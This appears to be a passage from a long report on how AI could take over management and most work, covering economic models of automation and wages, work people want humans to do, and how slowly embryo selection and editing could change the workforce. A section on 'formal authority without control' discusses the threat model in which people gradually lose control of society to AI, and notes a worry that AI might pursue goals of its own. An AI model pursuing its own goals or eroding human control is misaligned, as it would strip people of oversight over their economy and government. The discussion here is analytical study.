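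Such rules work only if the person has the time and authority to disagree. An employee who has to approve 200 account suspensions in an eight-hour day, for example, has less than two and a half minutes for each. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that their part had been little more than symbolic.

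The United States has no general law of this kind. In 2025 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers.

### When checking stops paying

Where the law allows it, a firm has good reasons to let AI decide more. Claude Fable 5's best attempt at CEO-Bench cost $265 in fees to run a company for 500 simulated days, or about 53 cents a day. An AI can also change a thousand prices while a manager is still reading the first report. The expensive part is then the person who checks its decisions. That check pays for itself only if:

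error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error > cost of checking

The table uses invented figures to show how much checking would save per decision at a warehouse if a person caught half of the AI's errors.

| Decision | Cost of an error | Cost of checking | Saving if AI errs 5% of the time | Saving if AI errs 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of one product | $100 | $5 | $2.50 | $0.50 |
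| Next week's shifts | $1,000 | $15 | $25 | $5 |
| Building a second warehouse | $5 million | $20,000 | $125,000 | $25,000 |

The firm would never check individual prices. It would check the shifts at first and stop once the AI made fewer mistakes, but it would still check plans for a new building. This suggests that frequent, cheap decisions will pass to AI long before rare, expensive ones.

Better AI may also be harder to check, because the remaining mistakes are the ones people don't notice. If the firm's director caught only a tenth of the errors instead of half, checking the plans for the second warehouse would save just $5,000 at the lower error rate, a quarter of what the check costs.

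Competition strengthens these incentives, but only where delegation works. There, an owner who insists on approving every price may lose customers to a rival who doesn't. At present, a firm that copied Luna's shop would probably lose money, which would make its competitors more cautious about delegating.

### Formal authority without control

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society through many such sensible decisions, even if no AI rebels or deceives anyone. They think economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. People can also vote, strike or shop elsewhere, but those powers are stronger when firms and states depend on their cooperation.

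If AI did most of the work, this dependence would weaken. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less to fear from unhappy citizens. The companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws could help them replace more people. Citizens would still vote and shareholders would still elect directors, but both might rely on AI to understand what was happening and what they could do about it. Each step would be hard to refuse because whoever refused would fall behind. By the time people objected, they might no longer be able to reverse the changes.

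Oil states are a partial precedent. Political scientists have found that governments with large oil revenues tend to be less democratic, perhaps because they need less tax from their citizens. Norway remained a healthy democracy after it found oil, but it already had strong institutions and still needed its people to work.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that people would lose influence this way if AI systems reliably did what their users intended and making them do so took few resources. People could then ask their own AI whether they were losing influence and how to keep it, and get truthful answers. Owners would have little reason to let their companies gradually stop serving their interests. Greenblatt worries more that AI might have goals of its own, or that a small group of people might use it to seize power.

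This objection works better for people who own a lot than for those who don't. A shareholder with a loyal AI can vote to replace a board, but an equally loyal AI may only be able to explain to a warehouse worker why warehouse workers are no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues could also reply that knowing about a race doesn't stop it, as with AI companies that say they would like to slow down but find it hard to do so alone.

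History also partly supports the critics. In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described how the shareholders of large American companies had lost most day-to-day control to professional managers. Shareholders have nevertheless done well since, because courts, takeovers and the threat of dismissal kept managers acting roughly in shareholders' interests. Those safeguards relied on people who could understand what managers were doing. It is unclear whether they would work on AI managers that think much faster than any judge or investor.

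The argument seems strongest as a warning about what to measure. Counting human directors would not reveal whether AI had taken over their decisions. It would be much more informative to measure how often directors reject an AI's advice and whether the business could still run if they did.

### Before or after other work

One big reason AI could take over management more easily than physical work is that management consists mostly of reading, talking and deciding. A firm doesn't have to wait for robots, and one AI manager can direct hundreds of people or machines. Luna was hiring shop assistants when no robot could have replaced them.

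However, much of management is difficult to train AI on because the work is slow and hard to check. Laboratories could instead train AI on simulated companies, which give a clear score within hours. But the results of CEO-Bench and FM-Bench match poorly, which suggests that a model could become very good at one simulation without becoming a good manager. Hong found at Epoch AI that general reliability is a problem too.

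Different parts of management will probably pass to AI at very different times. In many firms, software already allocates tasks and monitors workers, while people still do the work itself. Pricing, ordering and the first stages of hiring seem likely to follow within a few years, because mistakes there are usually inexpensive and easy to notice. Choosing a strategy could take much longer. Economists gave a 14% chance that AI could match a competent chief executive by 2030, and even then owners would have to trust it with their money.

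Legal responsibility may not pass to AI unless legislatures change the law, and they have little reason to. Someone who has been cheated or unfairly fired wants to sue a person or company with money, and governments want someone they can punish. Firms may pay people mainly to take the blame, much as some companies already hire local directors who sign documents and decide little.

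## How the last human tasks limit the transition

If machines did everything in the economy except a few jobs, such as calming a confused patient at night or answering for a company in court, those jobs might hold back the rest of the economy a great deal or hardly at all. The effect would depend on how well an abundance of other goods and services could make up for a shortage of human work.

### A model in which every task is needed

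Economists often describe output as a combination of many tasks that cannot fully replace one another. A restaurant with unlimited cooking and nobody to wash up soon runs out of plates. If all tasks are equally important, the usual formula is:

*Y* = (average of *y*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1))

Here *Y* is output, and *y* is the amount of each task that gets done. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, sets how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. As *σ* approaches zero, output depends only on the scarcest task. If *σ* is 1 or more, an unlimited amount of a single task makes output unlimited. When *σ* is 0.5, the formula simplifies to:

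*Y* = 1 / (average of 1/*y*)

Suppose 100 workers each do one of 100 tasks, so every *y* is 1 and output is 1. Machines then take over 50 of the tasks and do unlimited amounts of them for free, so 1/*y* for those tasks falls to zero. If the displaced workers move to the other 50 tasks, each of these has two workers and 1/*y* is a half. The average of 1/*y* over all 100 tasks is a quarter, so output is 4. If the displaced workers cannot move, the average is a half and output is 2.

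| Share of tasks that machines do | Output if workers move | Output if workers can't move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 100 |

Going from 90% to 99% multiplies output by as much as the first 90% did.

All the income in this example goes to people, because nobody pays for what machines supply free in unlimited amounts. Labor's share of income stays at 100% even when machines do 99 of 100 tasks, and it falls to zero only when they can do the last one. The American labor share, now about half, could therefore in principle rise while machines take over work.

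Who gets the income depends on whether workers can move to the remaining tasks. When machines do 90% of tasks, everyone who still has work earns 100 times the old wage in either case. But if workers can't move, only ten of the hundred have work, and the other ninety earn nothing.

### When machines are scarce

Machines cost money, and their number is limited. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show that wages then depend on whether the number of tasks machines can do grows faster than the number of machines.

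Suppose there are nine artificial workers for every person, and each does as much as a person at any task it can do at all. With *σ* at 0.5 and people free to move, the formula gives:

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 9 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% or more | 10 | 1 | 10% |

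Wages rise at first because people do the scarce tasks that all the machine work depends on. Wages later fall as people crowd into fewer tasks. At 90% automation, there are just enough tasks that only people can do to keep everyone busy. Beyond that, some people have to do work that machines can also do, and no employer will pay them more than a machine costs.

Wages can collapse before machines can do every task, but having more machines delays the collapse. With 99 artificial workers per person, wages are still 30 times their starting level when machines can do 90% of tasks, and they fall back to the starting level only when machines can do 99%.

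In Korinek and Suh's model, tasks differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks get, and enough very complex ones remain, wages can rise forever. If machines can eventually do every human task, which seems a natural assumption because brains are finite, wages collapse. Korinek and Suh simulated full automation in five years and in 20, the range Geoffrey Hinton gave for AGI in 2023. Growth was around ten times faster than in their business-as-usual scenario, and wages collapsed as machines approached the last tasks. The model takes these timelines as inputs, so they are no more reliable than Hinton's guess.

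Another of their scenarios looks more like the present. AI quickly takes over a large block of work, perhaps most office jobs, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse, then recover once investors have built enough machines to make labor relatively scarce again. That recovery could be slow if the machines in short supply are robots.

### Why Jones and Tonetti expect slow growth

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call scarce tasks "weak links" and set *σ* at 0.3, which makes these tasks even more limiting than in the examples above. They calculate that if machines became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, output would rise by only 18%.

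That figure excludes any other work the displaced office workers might do. If they all took up the remaining human work, the same formula would give a gain of nearly 50%. The result also depends heavily on *σ*. Jones and Tonetti's estimate of the gain is 50% if *σ* is 0.5 and 238% if it is 0.75.

Jones and Tonetti studied American industries since 1950 to estimate how automation has affected growth. A firm switches to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself brings almost no gain. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people, by about 3.6 percentage points a year in private business. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

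Nobody has recorded when machines took over each task, so the two economists asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum advantage of machines in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

Their forecasts also include research feedback, since machines gradually take over the work of finding new ideas:

| Assumption about machines | Growth |
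|---|---|
| They improve as they have in private business | 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| They improve everywhere as they have in the computer industry | 6.1% by 2030, 9.6% by 2040, infinite income shortly before 2060 |

Income becomes infinite only if no task permanently requires people. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls towards the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains have to wait until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

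The paper is preliminary, and its numbers have changed between versions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes a version in which AI raises output by only 4% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) quotes another version, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario. The blogger thinks even that is too slow and expects at least 30%, mainly because they think automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

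Jones and Tonetti's fastest case looks cautious about office work. In it, machines improve about 10 percentage points a year faster than people, while Roodman and Bye found that the price of a fixed level of AI ability was falling 13-fold a year. But when the weakest links limit output, doing the same tasks ever more cheaply soon stops helping. The disagreement is about how quickly machines take on new tasks, and the history of tractors and typewriters may be a poor guide to a machine that can learn many jobs at once.

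### A model with much faster growth

*GATE* (2025) describes an Epoch AI model that also treats tasks as weak links but produces far faster growth. With its default settings, the model projects that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, a rate that Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls extremely unlikely.

GATE's key assumption, as in Davidson's model, is that the share of tasks AI can do depends on effective compute. In the model, a planner who wants to maximize people's long-run consumption decides how much to invest in chips, research and ordinary machinery. More investment automates more tasks, which raises output and pays for more investment.

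Several simplifications make this loop too fast. AI in the model can do physical work without a robot. By default, displaced workers move instantly to whatever tasks remain. The planner also knows in advance that the investment will pay off, so it immediately spends 20% of world output on AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*. Users can slow growth in the model by switching on investor uncertainty, making workers unable to move, or assuming that AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research.

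Other omissions work in the opposite direction. GATE leaves out progress in every other technology, including any that AI might discover. Epoch AI advises against reading GATE's results as predictions, and the model is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter. It has no wages or prices, so it can't show what happens to workers' pay.

### What people earn when machines can do all essential work

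*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) is mainly about pay. Its model's two key assumptions are that AI can eventually do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. The model doesn't include dates.

Restrepo divides work by whether the economy needs more of it to keep growing. Such essential work probably includes producing energy and food, delivering goods and doing science, but might not include crafts, hospitality and live performance. Machines end up doing all the essential work, alone or alongside people, because otherwise a fixed number of people would hold back a growing economy. Machines may never take over some of the other work, because computing power is worth more elsewhere.

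People's wages then can't exceed the cost of the computing power that would replace them. Suppose an H100 chip costs $2 an hour to rent, or $336 for a week of continuous use. One chip might do the office work of 15 people, or only a fifth of one person's, depending on which of the earlier estimates of computing power per worker is used. The cap on an office worker's pay would be about $22 a week in the first case and $1,680 in the second.

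Even $22 might buy a lot if machines also made most goods very cheap. Restrepo argues that total wages would buy at least as much as they did before AGI. If 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI, they could produce what they did before. If that output were worth more than their current pay, the move would raise total output. In an efficient economy no such gain remains, so these workers must already earn at least what that output is worth.

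This argument applies to workers as a group. People who can do only one kind of work could still lose most of their income as soon as an AI learns to do it. Restrepo expects such sudden losses if chips are plentiful but the algorithms still need to improve. If chips are scarce, the changes are more gradual.

The argument also assumes that only computing power and human skill are scarce. A zone without AI would need farmland and electricity, and AI companies might outbid it for both. For this reason, Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* calls it highly plausible that wages will eventually be too low to live on. Restrepo replies that AI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land.

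In Restrepo's model, labor's share of income approaches zero regardless of how much wages can buy, because output keeps growing with computing power while the value of human work does not. Most income goes to the owners of the chips.

### Christiano's argument

In *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that human-level AI would make the economy grow at least ten times as fast, because robots can build more robots much faster than people can raise children and AI can also speed up research. He also argued that wages would fall, "probably very far". Most people would not work, and those who did would mainly provide services that others want from a human. He hoped people would still be fairly rich because they would own some of the machines.

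The models largely support the claim about growth once machines can do everything. Korinek and Suh get a roughly tenfold acceleration, and Jones and Tonetti get explosive growth. In Restrepo's model, output grows at least as fast as computing power. The world economy grows by about 3% a year, so 30% annual growth in computing power would be enough for a tenfold acceleration. Computing power recently grew by 160% in a year, though nobody knows how long it could keep growing even at 30%.

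The case for very fast growth is much weaker while some tasks still need people. *Three impacts of machine intelligence* predicts a gradual change, but barely discusses weak links, the remaining tasks that hold back total output. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth in 2040 is only about five times today's American rate. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected far slower growth, even by 2050.

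Christiano called falling wages the most robust of his predictions, but the models support it less well than his prediction about growth. In all of them, labor's share of income collapses at full automation, but a small share of a huge output can still be a good wage. Whether wages fall in absolute terms depends on how cheaply machines can replace people and on whether land and energy become scarce.

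The timing of the fall in wages is more convincing. Christiano expected wages to start falling, probably unequally, long before everyone became unemployable. In the example with nine artificial workers per person, wages start to fall when machines can do about 70% of tasks. In Robin Hanson's earlier model, from *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, wages also rise at first, alongside computer productivity, and later fall as fast as computer prices.

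### Work that people want people to do

People may keep doing some jobs even though machines could do them. Korinek and Suh call such jobs "nostalgic" and give priests and judges as examples. In their model, wages keep rising if there are enough of these jobs, even when full automation is technically possible.

Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, yet people still pay to watch human champions. Sport and much of worship seem safe from automation because people likewise want humans to do them. Elected office is safe as long as voters want to be governed by humans, and in most places the law requires officials to be human. But these occupations together make up well under 1% of American jobs. The United States has roughly half a million elected officials, most of them part-time, a few hundred thousand clergy and about 20,000 professional athletes.

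Care work employs far more people, including around four million home health and personal care aides in the United States. Jones and Tonetti expect people to go on helping patients with dementia and running kindergartens for at least several decades, but part of the reason is that machines are still bad at this work. Once machines are good at it, some people would still want a human companion at any price, while others might rather have a machine than a stranger help them bathe.

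Restrepo doubts that the "human touch" will protect many jobs. Few parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor just because it lacked empathy, and a patient might prefer an AI therapist that never tires and is always available. The argument is persuasive where people mainly want a result, but less so for a funeral or a football match, where human involvement is much of what people pay for.

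How much people would spend on human work depends on whether they accept machines as a substitute. If human services become *p* times as expensive relative to machine-made goods, then:

new spending ratio = old spending ratio × *p*^(1 − *σ*)

The spending ratio is spending on services that people want from humans divided by spending on everything else, and *σ* now measures how readily people switch between the two. Suppose these services start at 5% of spending and become 100 times as expensive relative to everything else.

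| *σ* | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 0.5% |

Nobody has measured this *σ* for services that an AI could provide equally well. Music suggests that it varies. Recorded sound put most cinema musicians out of work around 1930 because audiences were happy with the substitute, but concerts have survived. People may also want more human attention as they get richer, or come to value it because it is expensive. Either would raise the share.

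If the share reached a third or more, economic growth could look modest and wages could stay high while machines ran the farms, factories, power stations and offices. Slow growth would then be weak evidence that people still did most of the work.

Laws that reserve tasks for humans protect those tasks less certainly than they appear to. A human judge, like a human director, could just sign what an AI drafted, and legislatures would face growing pressure to stop requiring human judges if a human hearing cost thousands of times as much as an automated one.

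### Why the last few percent could take longest

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people therefore fell by about a third every 25 years. At that rate, it would take roughly 170 years to fall from 19% to 1%, more than twice as long as the period they studied. At ten times that rate, it would take about 17 years.

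In GATE, by contrast, once automation gets going, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same number of additional tasks, so the last tasks are no harder to automate than the first. This difference explains much of the gap between the two forecasts. There is little evidence about which curve is right for the last fifth of tasks.

The last human tasks will probably be automated slowly. Firms automate the easy tasks first, so those that remain tend to be rare, physical or dangerous to get wrong, and some, such as rewiring an old building, are all three. Rare tasks also produce little data for machines to learn from. In the *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) model, machines eventually take over every task if what they learn from each one carries over, directly or indirectly, to all the others. But where little carries over, a few sectors can automate quickly while the wider economy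 still runs mostly on human labor.

High pay for the last human tasks would be the main pressure to automate them. In the first example, people who do the last 10% of tasks earn 100 times the old wage. If electricians earned close to that, a robot that cost 50 times as much as an electrician does today would be cheaper than hiring a person, and builders would look for ways to avoid rewiring. AI researchers, human or artificial, would also have a strong incentive to automate the work. Technical weak links therefore seem likely to be automated or avoided within years or a few decades of machines mastering most other work.

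High pay does much less to drive the automation of work that people want other people to do, so such work may make up most of the last few percent of tasks. But this preference can't explain why AI researchers put full automation of labor as late as 2116, because Grace and colleagues told them to exclude such work.

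## How fast genetic engineering could change the human workforce

Genetic engineering could in principle make future workers healthier or more intelligent, and so improve the workforce faster than the 0.5% a year that Jones and Tonetti assume. American parents can already choose among embryos by predicted IQ, and several companies are working on lab-made eggs and edited embryos. But anyone conceived with these methods will need about twenty years to grow up.

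### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection starts with in vitro fertilization (IVF). A clinic typically collects 10 to 20 eggs and fertilizes the mature ones, and a few of the resulting embryos survive for five or six days, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). Clinics have long tested embryos for diseases caused by a single gene. Intelligence is harder to predict, because thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on it. Companies add up these effects to give each embryo a polygenic score, and parents can pick the embryo with the highest score.

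Nucleus Genomics, an American startup, offers predictions of intelligence, height and eye color and screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*. Other firms that sell polygenic screening include Orchid and Herasight, according to Business Standard. No federal law stops American parents from choosing an embryo for its predicted IQ, but British clinics may test embryos only for serious medical conditions that the regulator has approved. Professional organizations have called the companies' promises premature and reckless, according to *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026), but scientists are divided.

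The expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo, compared with picking one at random, is:

gain = *i*(*n*) × *r* × *σ* / √2

Here *n* is the number of embryos, and *i*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for ten embryos. The trait's standard deviation, *σ*, is 15 points for IQ, and *r* is the score's correlation with the trait within families. The formula divides by √2 because scores vary half as much, measured by variance, among embryos from the same parents as among unrelated people. With ten embryos, the gain is about 16.3 × *r* IQ points, so it depends almost entirely on *r*.

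### How well the scores predict

A score can look accurate but be of little use for choosing between siblings. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that a score may partly pick out well-off families whose children do well for social reasons. All of a couple's embryos would share those advantages, so *r* has to come from comparing siblings, whose genetic differences are almost random according to King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict*.

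*Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* used 3,306 pairs of non-identical British twins to separate how well polygenic scores predict differences within families from how well they predict differences between families. About half of the scores' predictive power for cognitive and educational traits came from differences between families. Among unrelated people, the best scores explain up to 11% of the variation in cognitive ability, a correlation of 0.33. Halving that correlation to remove the between-family part leaves about 0.17.

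The developers of one commercial score report a much higher figure. Among 4,642 pairs of British siblings, they found an *r* of 0.36 between their score and results on a 13-question reasoning test. Such a short test measures intelligence poorly, which lowers the measured correlation, and correcting for this raised *r* to about 0.45. The correction is reasonable, since parents presumably care about intelligence rather than test results. However, the developers kept their method secret, and one of the journal's three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless they disclosed it.

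Nucleus seems to assume a similar *r*. Its model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, the gain over a random embryo is half that, about 7 points, which implies an *r* of 0.44.

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that using any polygenic score to choose among ten embryos could gain at most about 6 points. The commercial developers' uncorrected figure gives 5.8, so the dispute may be largely about whether to correct for poor tests.

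The best-known estimates are higher still. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New Paper* (2013) announced a study of embryo selection by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. The version they published in 2014 estimated an average gain of 11.5 IQ points from selecting the embryo with the highest predicted IQ out of ten. This assumes that the embryos' predicted IQs have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which implies an *r* of 0.71.

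| Embryos | Gain if *r* = 0.17 (twin study) | Gain if *r* = 0.45 (commercial score) | Gain if *r* = 0.71 (Shulman and Bostrom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 12.0 | 18.8 |

Prediction seems to be improving. Gwern's *Embryo selection* calculated a gain of about 3 points from choosing among ten embryos using the best score available in 2016. If the commercial figure is right, the gain has more than doubled in a decade.

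Most couples will gain less than the table's figures for ten embryos, because they have only a few to choose from and not every embryo leads to a birth. Scores also work less well for people of non-European ancestry, because the original data came mostly from Europeans. For African Americans, the commercial score keeps about two-thirds of its effect, which would cut a 7.3-point gain to about 5 points.

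### Eggs and sperm from ordinary cells

Couples would have many more embryos if laboratories could make eggs or sperm from skin or blood. In 2016 the Japanese biologist Katsuhiko Hayashi and colleagues turned mouse skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs, which produced healthy pups. The company Conception reports in *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) that it has made the first early human eggs this way. Its scientists turned blood cells into stem cells and grew those into miniature ovaries with the eggs inside. They still have to grow the eggs to maturity.

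Sperm is at a similar stage. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania combined human stem cells with mouse tissue and transplanted them into live mice, where they developed into early sperm cells. Some began the cell division that produces sperm, but none fully matured, according to EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*. Others claim to have made human sperm outside the body. Delange (2026), in *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis*, considers it too early to sell the technique.

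The gain grows slowly as the number of embryos increases. At an *r* of 0.45, going from ten embryos to a hundred raises the gain from 7.3 points to 12, and going to a thousand raises it only to 15.5.

A more radical use is iterated embryo selection, which Shulman first described in 2009. A laboratory would pick the best embryos, turn their cells into eggs and sperm, combine those into new embryos and repeat. *Iterated embryo selection* notes that this fits several generations of selection into a fraction of the time one person takes to grow up. Five rounds of choosing the best of ten could yield a total gain of about 37 points at an *r* of 0.45. The real gain would be smaller, because each round uses up some of the variation and the new embryos differ increasingly from the people whose data produced the score. Crossing embryos from a single couple would also mean inbreeding, so the laboratory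 would need many donors. The child would be only distantly related to most of them, which few parents are likely to want.

### Editing embryos

Editing could add gene variants that neither parent has, while selection can only choose among the combinations that two parents produce. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first edited babies, twins he had tried to make resistant to HIV, and he went to prison for it. He used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place so that the cell changes the sequence when it repairs the cut.

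The cuts and repairs can go wrong. Newer versions of CRISPR avoid cutting through both strands of the DNA, and in one recent study of ordinary body cells they caused unintended insertions or deletions in fewer than one in 500 edits. A harder problem is that CRISPR may edit only some of an embryo's cells. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it can't be sure the rest were edited correctly.

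Several American startups are working on embryo editing anyway:

- **Preventive**, whose backers include OpenAI's Sam Altman and Coinbase's Brian Armstrong, wants to find out whether editing can safely correct severe genetic diseases.
- **Origin Genomics** launched in March 2026 and has a similar aim. Origin Genomics promises to work only in the United States, under independent ethical oversight. By September it was testing its method on cells in New York, as Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reports.
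- **Bootstrap Bio** is also interested in enhancement, and its website asks why only the smart should have "smart genes". It was already raising money in mid-2025, according to Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025).

No company can legally start a pregnancy with an edited embryo in the United States. For about a decade, Congress's annual spending bills have included a rider that bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would do so. Congress could drop the rider in any year, and companies could go abroad.

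Estimates of when the technology will be ready for pregnancies differ widely. The fertility specialist Paula Amato, who now advises Preventive, said in June 2025 that it was three to five years away. Max Berry, co-founder of the biotech company Nucleostream, thought a well-funded team could do it in a foreign country within 12 to 24 months. Three scientific societies estimated that research into the risks alone would take much more than a decade.

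The medical market for embryo editing is tiny, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disorder can use IVF and choose a healthy embryo. According to Undark, a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders found that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples who would pass one of them on to every embryo. Berry concluded that editing is really only useful for enhancement.

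Enhancing intelligence through gene editing would take many edits. Suppose that 10,000 variants affect IQ equally, that each comes in two equally common versions, and that together they explain half of the variation in IQ. Changing one copy of one variant would then add 0.15 points, so matching the 7.3 points from embryo selection would take about 50 edits. At a rate of one unintended insertion or deletion per 500 edits, an embryo with 50 edits would have about a 10% chance of at least one. Researchers also often don't know whether a variant in a polygenic score itself raises intelligence or is just located near one that does.

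### From births to workers

A child whose parents choose an embryo in 2027 will start work around 2050. If people work from age 22 to 67 and the number of births stays constant, half the workforce will come from selected embryos about 45 years after half of newborns do. So even if every birth from 2027 on involved embryo selection, it would take until around 2072 for half of workers to come from selected embryos.

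Real uptake would be far slower, since only 2.6% of American births in 2023 involved IVF. The table uses a gain of 7.3 IQ points per selected person.

| Share of births that use selection | Half of births | Half of workers | Average gain across all workers in 2072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every birth from 2027 | 2027 | About 2072 | 3.7 points |
| 10% in 2040, then rising as fast as tractors' share of farm power did | About 2057 | About 2101 | 0.4 points |
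| 2.6%, if every IVF couple selects and IVF doesn't spread | Never | Never | 0.1 points |

Even the middle row is optimistic, because IVF use would have to reach nearly four times the present rate by 2040. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 61% of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. But answering a survey is much easier than going through IVF, which involves hormone injections and surgery. Lab-made eggs would remove both, so they might raise uptake more than they raise the gain per child. Falling birth rates would slow the change, because a smaller share of workers would be new each year.

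If each IQ point raised a worker's output by 1%, roughly in line with the link between IQ and pay, using embryo selection for every birth from 2027 would make output about 4% higher in 2072. In a survey by Karger and colleagues, economists expected rapid AI progress to make the American economy 25% larger by 2050.

Edited genes would spread even more slowly if only a few people had them. Teller estimates in *What will destroy us first* that 1,000 "superbabies" would lead to only about 30,000 possible carriers of their genes after 300 years. At that rate, the number of possible carriers would double every 61 years, whereas the capacity to run AI agents recently grew 4.6-fold in one year.

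The LEAP experts' median date for AI that can do office work is 2050, about when the first children selected in 2027 would start work. Selection has time to change the workforce substantially only if AI arrives as late as the latest forecast dates. In the middle row of the table, nearly four-fifths of workers would be selected by 2116, the date that AI researchers gave for full automation of labor.

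### Hsu's case for advancing together

Averages may be the wrong measure if a few exceptional people drive progress. The physicist Stephen Hsu, co-founder of the embryo-testing company Genomic Prediction, argued this in Nautilus magazine in the mid-2010s. He pointed out that a handful of geniuses, including Alan Turing and John von Neumann, led the computer revolution. He thought AI research was pushing even very bright people to their limits, and he found it hard to imagine steady progress without a deeper understanding of how neural networks work.

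Hsu expected a feedback loop instead. Smarter people would invent better machine learning, which would predict traits better from DNA, which would help produce still smarter people. Hsu thought the genetic side of this loop would probably have begun by 2050, and so answered "yes" rather than choosing one when asked whether AI or genetic modification would have the greater impact that year.

Hsu estimated that improving every relevant variant would raise intelligence by about 100 standard deviations, to an IQ of over 1,000. In the example with 10,000 variants, an average person carries about 10,000 copies of the less favorable versions, and changing them all at 0.15 points each would add 1,500 points, which is also 100 standard deviations. This assumes that the effects keep adding up far beyond the intelligence of any human who has ever lived, and nobody knows whether they would.

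Machine learning has helped improve polygenic scores, so part of the feedback loop between AI and genetic engineering works. But AI progress has not required smarter people or a deep theory of neural networks. All the growth in METR's time horizons since 2019 happened without any genetic change in the researchers. The genetic half of the loop is also much slower. A laboratory can train a better model within months, while an embryo selected for higher intelligence would take more than twenty years to become a researcher.

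### Slowing AI until enhanced people can help

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from this difference in speed and want to delay AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, co-founder of the Berkeley Genomics Project, a nonprofit that promotes human genetic engineering, thinks AI is "pretty likely to completely destroy the world". He hopes a more intelligent next generation would have a better chance of preventing that. If the main obstacle to making AI safe is a shortage of brilliant researchers, then having more time and more of those researchers would help.

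*Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020) notes that dramatic genetic changes could have a large impact even if they reached only a small fraction of people. They might especially speed up research that depends more on genius than on money.

Today's embryo selection would add few geniuses, however. About 5,000 of the children born in the United States each year will have an IQ above 145, if IQ follows a normal distribution. Raising the average IQ of all 96,000 IVF babies by 7.3 points would add roughly 450, or 9%. Adding many more would require iterated selection or large-scale editing, and neither is ready.

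It also requires a very long delay to AI. Even the delay that the AI Futures Project proposed would end in 2040, when a child selected in 2027 would be about 12. Governments would have to hold AI back until the mid-2050s for even a first group of selected people to finish graduate school, or later if they had to wait for iterated selection. These people also might not work on safety. Some might build more powerful AI, and Kokotajlo also lists, as a possible effect, an increase in the number of people capable of causing great harm.

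### Side effects, consent and inequality

Many genes affect more than one trait, so selecting for intelligence could raise the risk of other problems. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. The developers of the commercial score compared siblings and found less heart and metabolic disease in those with higher scores, and no substantial harm to other traits. Editing carries more risk because it could create combinations of genes that have never occurred in a natural population. Teller doubts that any parent would let scientists alter thousands of a baby's genes when many of those genes have several functions.

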